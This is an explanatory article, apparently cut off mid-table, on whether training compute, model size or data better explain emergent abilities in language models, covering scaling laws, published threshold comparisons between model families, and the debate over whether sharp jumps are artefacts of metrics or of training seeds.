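# Training compute, parameters and data as explanations of emergent abilities in language models

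## What does it mean to say that training compute causes new abilities?

A language model is a computer program that, given the start of a passage, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are pieces of text such as short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. The model computes these probabilities using a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, an algorithm runs the model on an enormous body of text, compares its prediction at each position with the token that follows, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more likely.

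Bigger language models trained on more text are better at predicting text. They can also do things they weren't specifically trained to do, such as adding three-digit numbers or answering law exam questions, which small models often cannot do at all. A common explanation is that the bigger models had more training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. If this is right, it is very useful, because developers can calculate that number before training begins. But "compute causes abilities" can mean at least two different things, one much easier to defend than the other.

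### Loss, prompting and emergence

Pretraining reduces a score called the loss. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens is about 13.5%.

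A pretrained model only continues text, so a tester has to put the task into the text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did this with OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In few-shot prompting, the tester writes some solved examples, such as English sentences with their French translations, and adds an unsolved one for the model to complete. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, which is what fits into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 can take in at once. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction. The parameters don't change during prompting, so the capacity to do the task must come from pretraining.

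In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Read literally, this definition covers any skill that grows slowly from nothing. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it leaves out the suddenness and unpredictability that Wei and colleagues clearly had in mind. In the paper's fuller description, performance stays near chance up to some scale and then climbs well above it, and nobody could have predicted the climb by extrapolating from smaller models. The point of emergence is the value of compute (or of parameters, tokens or loss) at which performance first rises above chance.

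In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) find that most papers use Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence. They prefer a stricter standard from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, which requires evidence that the network has reorganised itself internally around some simpler mechanism. Researchers have yet to check most reported abilities against that standard. The dispute over compute is about when a behaviour shows up in tests, so Wei and colleagues' behavioural definition is the one that matters for it.

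### Counting the operations

Write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of tokens in training, and C for training compute. The unit of C is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. For transformers, the standard design of language model, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave an estimate that researchers still use:

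C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the number of operations that involve each parameter when the model processes one token during training. Nearly all parameters are in matrices, which the model multiplies by lists of numbers to process a token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations.

The backward pass calculates how to change the parameters. For each matrix, it computes how the loss would change with the matrix's parameters and how it would change with the matrix's inputs. The second calculation is needed because those inputs are the output of the previous layer, whose parameters must also be adjusted. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the one in the forward pass and takes 2 operations per parameter, so the backward pass takes 4 operations per parameter. JAX's *All the Transformer Math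 You Need to Know*, a tutorial for users of a machine-learning library, derives the same total from the matrices.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs

A machine that did 10¹⁵ operations every second would take ten years over it.

The formula leaves out the operations a transformer uses to compare the tokens in a passage with one another, which involve no parameters. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this term because it is small when a model is wide relative to the length of text it takes in; by their own expression, it is under 2% of the forward pass for GPT-3. The formula also assumes that the backward pass takes exactly twice as many operations as the forward pass, which is not always true. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes that the ratio is 1:1 in a network's first layer,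 which has no earlier layer to pass anything back to. These omissions make little difference in practice. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared a detailed count with 6ND for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the detailed count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate.

Very different models can have the same C. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the formula to recent open models, including Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOPs, slightly more than GPT-3's, though it has about a hundredth of the parameters and was trained on 120 times as much text. If compute alone determined abilities, the two models should be about equally able.

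### From compute to loss

Hoffmann and colleagues, at the company DeepMind, trained over 400 models to find out how best to divide a budget between parameters and tokens. They summed up the results in a scaling law, a fitted formula for the final loss. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they then built on the strength of it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because several words could often come next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by about 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts B/D^β by about 18%. Each doubling leaves the other term unchanged, so increasing only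 the parameters or only the tokens soon reduces the loss very little.

For any budget C, the compute-optimal model is the one whose division between N and D gives the lowest loss. Here are the losses that the formula gives for three ways of dividing GPT-3's budget of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs.

| Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 trillion | 0.28 | 0.07 | 2.04 |
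| 24 billion | 2.2 trillion | 0.12 | 0.14 | 1.95 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

The rows make up a small IsoFLOP comparison, a set of models with equal compute divided differently between parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a larger one at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, gave each model enough tokens to use up the budget, and plotted final loss against size. Loss was always lowest at an intermediate size. It was higher for models that were too small and for those that were too large and so saw too little text.

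They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as the training budget grows. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gave rise to the popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now deliberately train small models on far more tokens than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter.

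The formula was fitted to data, so the second decimals in the table should not carry much weight. Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods put the best size for GPT-3's budget at roughly twice the 24 billion parameters above, though the formula gives nearly the same loss at both sizes. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed their data and fitted the formula again, and Epoch AI warned afterwards that work relying on the original values might need revising. The formula is even less reliable when extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that it describes the original runs well but predicts the loss of larger runs less accurately the more their compute exceeds that of the original runs.

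### Why compute cannot vary on its own

To find out whether one thing causes another, we usually change the first, hold everything else fixed, and see what happens to the second. This is impossible with compute in an ordinary model, because C is 6 times N times D, so changing C means changing N or D. Similarly, a farmer can't test whether a field's area affects the harvest apart from its length and width, because changing the area means changing at least one of them.

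The problem was worse in early model families, because they varied parameters but not the amount of training data. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, so parameters and compute both rose 1,400-fold. When an ability appears partway along that series, we can't tell which of the two was responsible. Wei and colleagues knew this. They plotted abilities against compute and again against parameters, got curves of similar shape, and wrote that no single measure captures all of scale.

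Experiments can still test whether anything else affects a model's abilities when C is held constant. If compute is the whole explanation, models trained with equal compute should gain the same abilities, regardless of how their developers divided that compute between parameters and data, what text they used, or how they trained the models.

For the loss, the Chinchilla formula already implies an answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) replaces D with compute divided by parameters, which with the factor of 6 gives:

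L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

Even for a fixed C, the loss depends on the model's size, N. According to the formula, a compute-optimal model would have reached GPT-3's loss with about a third of GPT-3's compute. That difference is expensive, but it is small next to the 1,400-fold range of compute within the GPT-3 family. So compute may be a decent summary of N and D together, as long as the budget is not split between them in too unusual a way. Whether this holds for abilities as well as for loss has to be tested by experiment.

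Mixture-of-experts models weaken the link between parameters and compute because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Trinity Large, another model in *UberWeb*'s list, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token, so N in 6ND is 13 billion. A developer can therefore add parameters to such a model while barely changing training compute, but increasing compute still requires more active parameters or more tokens.

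### The budget claim and the threshold claim

"Compute causes abilities" might mean that a larger compute budget, sensibly spent, brings abilities that a smaller one does not. We can call this the budget claim. It makes good causal sense despite the difficulty above, because people decide on budgets. One could test it by giving a laboratory ten times the compute, letting its engineers choose the model size and the amount of text, and seeing what the new model can do. The claim leaves open whether the parameters or the tokens produced the new abilities.

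The threshold claim, which is far stronger, is that an ability appears at about the same number of training FLOPs regardless of model size, data or method. If this were true, anyone who knew the threshold for an ability could predict which models would have it from their training compute alone.

The same evidence can support the first claim and count against the second. Wei and colleagues report that on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, and LaMDA models until it reached about 10²³. Scores rose with more compute in both families, as the budget claim predicts, but LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before they did.

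How much this weakens the threshold claim depends on how precisely we know where each ability emerges. Each family has only a handful of model sizes, so the true point of emergence could be anywhere between the largest model that failed and the smallest that succeeded. For GPT-3, that is between 1.2 and 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs. A factor of five could also count as "about the same" when budgets span many orders of magnitude. A model that stayed at chance with more compute than another model needed to succeed would refute the claim more clearly. Wei and colleagues never made the threshold claim. They write that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed, and that better data could bring it out with less compute.

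The phrase "sensibly spent" makes the budget claim hard to test. If a bigger model fails to gain an ability, a defender can always reply that its developers used the compute badly. A fair test therefore needs a standard for sensible spending that is set before the results are known. The obvious candidate is a compute-optimal split between parameters and data, with broadly similar training text.

### From budget to ability

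Between the money and the ability there are several steps:

compute budget → parameters and tokens → pretraining loss → ability

The first step is a decision plus arithmetic. Developers choose N and D, and 6ND has to stay within the budget.

The second step, from parameters and tokens to loss, also depends on the training method, which the 6ND estimate doesn't take into account. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters with each of two optimisers, the algorithms that use the results of the backward pass to change the parameters. The newer optimiser, AdamW, gave better results at the same model size and with the same number of tokens. They also found that results are noticeably worse when the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, follows a schedule more than 25% longer than the training run.

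The content of the data also matters, because the values of E, A and B are specific to one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their IsoFLOP runs on computer code and on a different set of web text, the best division of the compute budget was much the same, but a loss of 2 nats on code does not indicate the same ability as a loss of 2 nats on novels.

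The content of the training text also matters at the last step, from loss to ability, and probably matters more there. The loss is an average over all the training text. Three-digit sums make up a tiny share of that text, so the average can fall a lot without any improvement in arithmetic, and no reduction in loss on purely English text will teach a model Persian. CSET describes the resulting pattern, in which loss falls smoothly as models scale but performance on individual tasks is much choppier. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that scaling laws for loss predict how much a model improves, but not which skills it gains or in what order. The order does not seem arbitrary, however. Across 45 pairs of models, skills appeared in a similar order during training, with a correlation of 0.81.

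Whether a model gains an ability can also depend on chance. Two training runs can use the same compute, parameters and data but differ in their seed, which determines the random starting values and the order of the data. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues in which models of the same scale either solved a task reliably or failed it completely, depending on the seed. Larger models succeeded more often. For tasks like these, more compute makes an ability more likely, but the ability doesn't appear at a single number of FLOPs.

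## What is the evidence for compute over model size?

The belief that compute drives progress in AI is older than the idea of emergent abilities. Three texts from 2019 and 2020 made the case for it, but none was written to show that compute matters more than parameter count.

### Where the compute view came from

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation work best in the long run. In chess, most researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving,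 while built-in knowledge helps at first and then gets in the way. He compares computation with human expertise, not with parameter count, and learning played only a small part in the 1997 chess program. The essay supports something like the budget claim over decades, but gives no reason to expect a particular ability at a particular budget.

Kaplan and colleagues measured the relationship for language models. When they divided each compute budget in the best way they could find, loss was proportional to C^−0.05, so ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. They found similar laws for parameters and data, and concluded that all three have to grow together. But they advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. They estimated that a budget ten times larger should go to a model about five times larger, trained on only about twice as much data. "Big models may be more important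 than big data," they wrote. Hoffmann and colleagues' equal-growth rule later replaced this advice. Kaplan and colleagues also warned that a smoothly falling loss could hide abrupt changes in what models can do, just as steady economic growth doesn't reveal which new technologies are behind it.

The writer Gwern drew the bolder conclusion in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3. Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. For example, a network can lower its loss at first by memorising particular sums, which takes less room than a general procedure for addition. But it can't memorise every sum on the internet, so after enough examples and adjustments it learns the general procedure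 instead.

Gwern's argument is as much about data and training as about size, and Gwern mostly treats the three as growing together. Unlike GPT-3, its predecessor GPT-2 had not learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples. Gwern guesses that GPT-2 was too small or too shallow, or perhaps hadn't been trained for long enough on enough data. This leaves open whether size or compute explains the difference. Gwern didn't know of anyone who had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's new abilities would appear.

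The view still has followers. In a December 2025 essay, excerpted on the blog New Savanna, Samuel Albanie calls it the "Compute Theory of Everything". He thinks people come to believe it when the effects of scale shock them in a field they know well, not when they hear others discuss it.

### The thresholds in the 2022 survey

Most of the early data on when abilities appear comes from Wei and colleagues, who collected results from several families of models. They plotted these results against training FLOPs in their main figures and against parameters in an appendix. They offered little argument for this choice beyond citing Hoffmann and colleagues, though compute does reflect both parameters and tokens. They didn't plot results against data size because many developers had trained every model in a family on the same number of tokens, so each of those families would have formed a vertical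 line.

The survey strongly supports the budget claim. Two of its co-authors sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, by how scores changed with scale. They list 25 tasks on which performance was near chance until the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA models, and another 42 that no model could do until Google's PaLM family, whose largest member used about eight times GPT-3's compute. On 14 of those 42, however, a mid-sized PaLM with less compute than GPT-3 was enough. No model could do a further 45 tasks.

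For some of the thresholds, the table below shows the largest model in the family that was still at chance and the smallest that was clearly above chance. The figures come from the survey's list of models. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from law to chemistry, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Ability | Family | Largest model at chance | Smallest model above chance | Compute ratio |
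|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting toxic comments | Gopher | 1.4 billion, 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 7.1 billion, 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs | 5 |
| Three-digit sums, two-digit products | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion, 1.2 × 10²² | 13 billion, 2.3 × 10²² | 2 |
| Three-digit sums, two-digit products | LaMDA | 29 billion, 2.3 × 10²² | 69 billion, 1.2 × 10²³ | 5 |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 billion, 2.3 × 10²² | 175 billion, 3.1 × 10²³ | 14 |
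| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion, 1.3 × 10²² | 280 billion, 5.5 × 10²³ | 43 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion, 8.5 × 10²¹ | 70 billion, 5.6 × 10²³ | 66 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion, 2.9 × 10²³ | 540 billion, 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 |

The first successes range from about 10²² to more than 10²⁴ FLOPs, so there is no general level of compute at which models become capable. The survey's table of thresholds gives only the compute of the first model that succeeded, so it doesn't show how wide the gaps in the last column are. For MMLU in the Chinchilla family, the point of emergence could be anywhere in a 66-fold range of compute.

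Wei and Tay's (2022) blog post for a wider audience, *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, gives rounder numbers for the training compute at which abilities emerge: above 10²² FLOPs for arithmetic and MMLU, and above 10²⁴ for Word in Context. They add that the scale can differ between tasks and models. Readers could still easily take these figures as fixed thresholds, but "above 10²²" is a very loose lower bound for MMLU, since the first GPT-3 model to beat guessing used about thirty times that much.

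Some thresholds also depend on how the test's questions were chosen. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common falsehoods, no GPT-3 model beat guessing, while the largest Gopher model beat it by more than 20 percentage points. Gopher was trained with more compute, but the questions were also chosen adversarially against GPT-3.

### Word in Context

In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gets half the answers right. The largest GPT-3 model, given one solved example, did no better than guessing. With more examples, it answered about 55% of the development questions correctly, but Wei and colleagues note that this gain didn't seem to come from scale and wasn't repeated on the test set.

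Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 failed the test because it processes text from left to right, so it can't use later words when it processes an earlier one. They suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Chinchilla, trained with nearly twice GPT-3's compute, then failed the test as well, which made it seem that scale alone wouldn't help.

PaLM also processes text from left to right. Its 540-billion-parameter version, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, scored well above chance without the redesign that Brown and colleagues had proposed.

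This result illustrates Sutton's lesson well. Knowledgeable people had blamed the design, but eight times the compute was enough. (A model reading in both directions might also have succeeded.) However, the result is very weak evidence for compute over size. Google trained all three PaLM models on 780 billion tokens, so going from 62 to 540 billion parameters multiplied both parameters and compute by 8.7. PaLM 540B also had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and nearly eight times as many as Chinchilla. If only size mattered, we would expect the same result.

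### Why most of the curves can't settle it

The same problem affects most of the survey. In the GPT-3 family, as in PaLM, every model was trained on the same amount of text, so compute is the number of parameters times a constant. Scaling plots use logarithmic axes, on which multiplying by a constant moves every point sideways by the same distance. The curve against compute therefore has the same shape as the curve against parameters, for any number of tasks and however sharp the jumps are.

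Comparisons between model families are more informative, provided the families were trained on different amounts of data. If compute determines when an ability appears, different families should gain it at similar compute even when their models differ in size. If size determines it, they should gain it at similar parameter counts. But families also differ in their training text and methods, so the most useful comparisons are between families that are otherwise alike.

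### Gopher and Chinchilla

The closest match is between two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to use the same compute budget better, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as many tokens. Both budgets are between 5 and 6.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, depending on the counting method, which is close enough to treat them as equal.

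Gopher and Chinchilla both scored well above chance on MMLU, while the 7-billion-parameter models in their families scored at about chance. At face value, this favours compute. With GPT-3 included, the first models to succeed in the three families differ by a factor of four in parameters but by less than two in compute. Chinchilla shows that MMLU doesn't take hundreds of billions of parameters, although results from GPT-3 and Gopher alone might have suggested that it does.

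This evidence doesn't rule out a lower parameter threshold. The models at chance on MMLU have at most 13 billion parameters, and those above chance have at least 70 billion. A threshold at 20 or 50 billion parameters fits all three families, and so does a compute threshold anywhere from 2.3 × 10²² to 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. A better test would be to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 13 trillion tokens, which would take about as much compute as Chinchilla. The model should score above chance if the ability depends on compute, but remain at chance if it depends on parameter count.

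The two models' scores are also evidence against compute as the explanation. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 BIG-Bench tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. In at least one MMLU subject, high-school mathematics, Gopher scored slightly below chance (23.7%) and Chinchilla scored above it (31.9%). Scores in single subjects are noisy, so this last result calls for some caution, but the averages leave little doubt that the two models differed in ability.

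Some of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher comes from changes other than how DeepMind divided the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues also switched to the AdamW optimiser, stored the parameters at higher precision during training, sampled the same collection of text in slightly different proportions, and changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They think the new tokenizer helps with mathematics and chemistry in particular. In a test on a model with 680 million parameters, the new optimiser and higher precision together clearly beat Gopher's set-up. So we can't say how many of Chinchilla's extra points came from the better split. This matters less for the threshold claim, under which neither the split nor the training method should make much difference.

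A third model, Megatron-Turing NLG, has 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, which comes to 8.6 × 10²³ FLOPs by 6ND. It used roughly 1.5 times as much compute as Chinchilla and has more than seven times the parameters. Chinchilla still beat it on three of the four common-sense tests for which Hoffmann and colleagues report both models' scores, although ranking the models by either compute or size would not have put Chinchilla first. Most of the margins are small, and these are not tests on which large models go from guessing to succeeding.

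### Arithmetic in GPT-3 and LaMDA

The survey's arithmetic results test the two explanations more directly, but they don't favor either one. LaMDA needed about five times as much training compute as GPT-3 to succeed, and also about five times as many parameters (69 billion compared with 13 billion). The two models were trained on almost the same number of tokens, so their compute differs by about the same ratio as their size.

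The LaMDA model one size down has 29 billion parameters but was trained on only 132 billion tokens, for a total of 2.30 × 10²² FLOPs. It scored close to zero on the arithmetic test, although the GPT-3 model that succeeded on the same test used almost identical compute, 2.31 × 10²² FLOPs.

GPT-3 succeeded with 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA failed with 29 billion, so no fixed parameter threshold fits both results. A fixed compute threshold fits only if it lies between 2.30 and 2.31 × 10²² FLOPs, and the 6ND estimate isn't precise enough to support such a narrow range. Still, this is the best evidence in the survey that compute predicts better than size, because ranking the two models by parameters puts them in the wrong order, whereas their estimated compute is nearly equal.

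Something else must explain the different results. It could be how Google divided the compute between parameters and data. The Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.09 nats for the GPT-3 model that succeeded at arithmetic, 2.13 for the next smaller one, which failed, and 2.12 for the LaMDA model. By this measure, LaMDA was closer to the GPT-3 model that failed. But the formula's constants come from a different collection of text, and the two families also differ in their training data and tokenizers. The tokenizer could easily matter for arithmetic, because it determines whether a number is split into separate digits or irregular chunks.

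### What the survey concluded

Wei and colleagues give examples of abilities that other researchers later brought out at a smaller scale. For instruction following, one study found that extra training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only models with 68 billion or more. Soon afterwards, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. In other work, a short extra stage of pretraining with a different objective brought out several BIG-Bench abilities, using 0.1% extra compute according to the paper's title. These cases are consistent with the budget claim, since more compute still helps when the method stays the same, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that an ability appears at a fixed number of FLOPs.

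The survey also gives some tentative reasons why size might matter in its own right. A problem that takes many steps in sequence may need a network with at least as many layers, and answering factual questions from memory requires enough parameters to store the facts. If that is right, a small model would never gain some abilities, however long its developers trained it. Gwern's account of arithmetic suggests that training matters instead, because a network stops relying on memorised sums only after seeing enough of them. Neither argument includes numerical predictions that could be tested against the survey's data.

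Wei and colleagues plotted performance against compute, but they did not conclude that compute explains emergence. They also plotted MMLU scores against how well models predict a standard set of Wikipedia articles, and got much the same curve. They thought emergence was best seen as "a function of many correlated variables". Separating those variables means training more models for the purpose, and they considered it too expensive to test every difference at the scale of PaLM.

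## Is there a sharp threshold for compute to explain?

In the survey's plots, scores stay near chance for several model sizes and then climb, which raises the question of whether compute, size or data decides where the climb begins. A climb can look sudden even when the models improve gradually, either because of how testers score the answers or because researchers usually train only one model of each size.

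### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose the answer to a sum is five tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. Exact match, the usual metric for arithmetic, gives a point only for a perfect answer, so the model's average score is also p⁵.

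| Probability of each token being right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

From each row to the next, the model gets one fewer token wrong per answer, but exact matches rise by 3 points, then 14, then 42. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned to add.

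Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters. The probability p of a correct token is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly with scale, and the exact-match score for an answer of L tokens is about p^L. They measure scale in parameters, but the argument works just as well with compute.

It also implies that the point of emergence depends on the length of the answer. To get 10% of answers exactly right, a model needs a per-token accuracy p of 0.10 for a one-token answer, 0.63 for five tokens and 0.79 for ten. Two tasks could improve at the same rate per token and still seem to emerge at very different amounts of compute.

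Small tests make the jump look sharper. With p = 0.3, a model gets about one answer in 400 right, so on a test of 100 questions it would usually score zero. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their analysis, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest.

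The assumption that tokens are independent is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. They claim only that the formula gives curves of about the right shape.

### Testing the explanation

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped once the models were large enough. The paper then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer. On this measure the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of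 tokens in the answer.

Arithmetic in GPT-3 was one of the best-known examples of emergence, so this is a strong result. For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely mostly on published scores. In BIG-Bench, at most 5 of 39 metrics showed emergence, and over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed by hand appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. The 92% would mean less if most tasks used only those two metrics, but many BIG-Bench tasks have several, and the others usually showed no jump.

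"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored LaMDA's outputs directly, since they were available, using the Brier score. For a two-way choice, this score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right option. The jumps LaMDA had shown under the multiple-choice grade metric disappeared under the Brier score.

The researchers also created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks trained to compress and rebuild photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. When the researchers instead counted the images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, the same networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed similar jumps when they earned a point only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

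This shows that the choice of metric can create a jump, but not that it created all the jumps in language models. In the preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer and colleagues called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but in the conference version they called it "possibly responsible for some". In both, they wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

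### Jumps that survive a change of score

Berti and colleagues object to how the BIG-Bench analysis identified emergence. The analysis divided the total improvement across model sizes by the typical change from one size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). A task on which four successively larger models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a value of 8.5, too low to count as emergent, although most people would call the last step a jump. They also list tasks that still show jumps under the alternative scores, including periodic table and French-English translation tasks.

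Wei, the lead author of the 2022 survey, replies to the metric argument in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps become smooth when scored differently, but says that exact match is often what we care about. If someone asks for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is useless, and any partial credit would be arbitrary. He also shows a BIG-Bench task on the International Phonetic Alphabet for which even the loss on the right answers has a large kink, and other tasks whose partial-credit scores rise sharply at the same scale as their strict scores.

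Multiple-choice tests provide further counterexamples. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on one such test, MMLU, still has a threshold when measured with either of two continuous scores.

Averaging over questions can also hide gradual change. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts the questions in six emergent tasks by difficulty and scores them with a variant of the Brier score. On the hardest questions, performance gets worse with scale, then better. On the easiest, it gets better, then worse, then steadily better. These opposing trends can cancel out, so the average can stay flat across smaller models even while performance on the easy and hard questions is changing.

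Even when a smooth score exists, it may not help with prediction. Wei notes that in the 2022 survey, the loss on correct answers was already improving in small models whose accuracy was still at chance, but he and his colleagues could not use this to predict when accuracy would rise. Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, draws a comparison with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. We know to measure the height of an athlete's jump, but we may not know how to break a long chain of reasoning into parts that improve predictably, especially if no model has solved the task yet.

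A sharp jump in scores can look like evidence for compute. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) plots the scores of 19 models on a Korean reasoning test against training compute. Scores stay near zero and then surge between EXAONE 3.5 32B and Qwen2.5 14B. The Qwen model has fewer than half as many parameters but was trained on three times as many tokens, so the paper concludes that compute matters more than size.

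By the 6ND estimate, though, those ratios mean Qwen used only about 1.3 times as much compute, a small difference to explain such a large gain. The researchers suspect that the jump comes from errors adding up over several steps. In one part of the test, the last step is a simple division, which is not much of an emergent ability. They expect that breaking the tasks into smaller steps would reveal a straight-line trend, but this is a conjecture.

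### Same size, different seed

Most scaling curves show one training run per size, because training many large models is too expensive. If two runs of the same size can turn out very differently, the curve can mislead even when it uses a good metric.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers from scratch to measure how much runs differ. The two tasks were counting from one number to another and adding two long numbers, with the digits written in reverse order and hints marking their positions. The researchers tested whether the models could handle longer examples than those they had trained on. Counting models trained on lengths up to 30 and were tested at length 60, while addition models trained on lengths up to 35 and were tested at length 40. At each model size, the researchers used 250 seeds for counting and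 200 for addition.

They varied the number of layers and their width separately. Wider layers had more attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much information each position takes from earlier positions.

At many model sizes, the addition scores fell into a high group and a low group, and a larger share of runs fell into the high group as model size increased. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually around that point, as did the average score of those runs.

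The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer. This loss changes smoothly whenever the model's probabilities do, so strict scoring did not produce the two groups.

Suppose researchers train one model at each of five sizes. A failed run always scores 5%, while successful runs become more common and score higher as size increases.

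| Size | Chance of success | Score if successful | Average over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 45% | 21% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 38% |
| 4 | 80% | 75% | 61% |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 86% |

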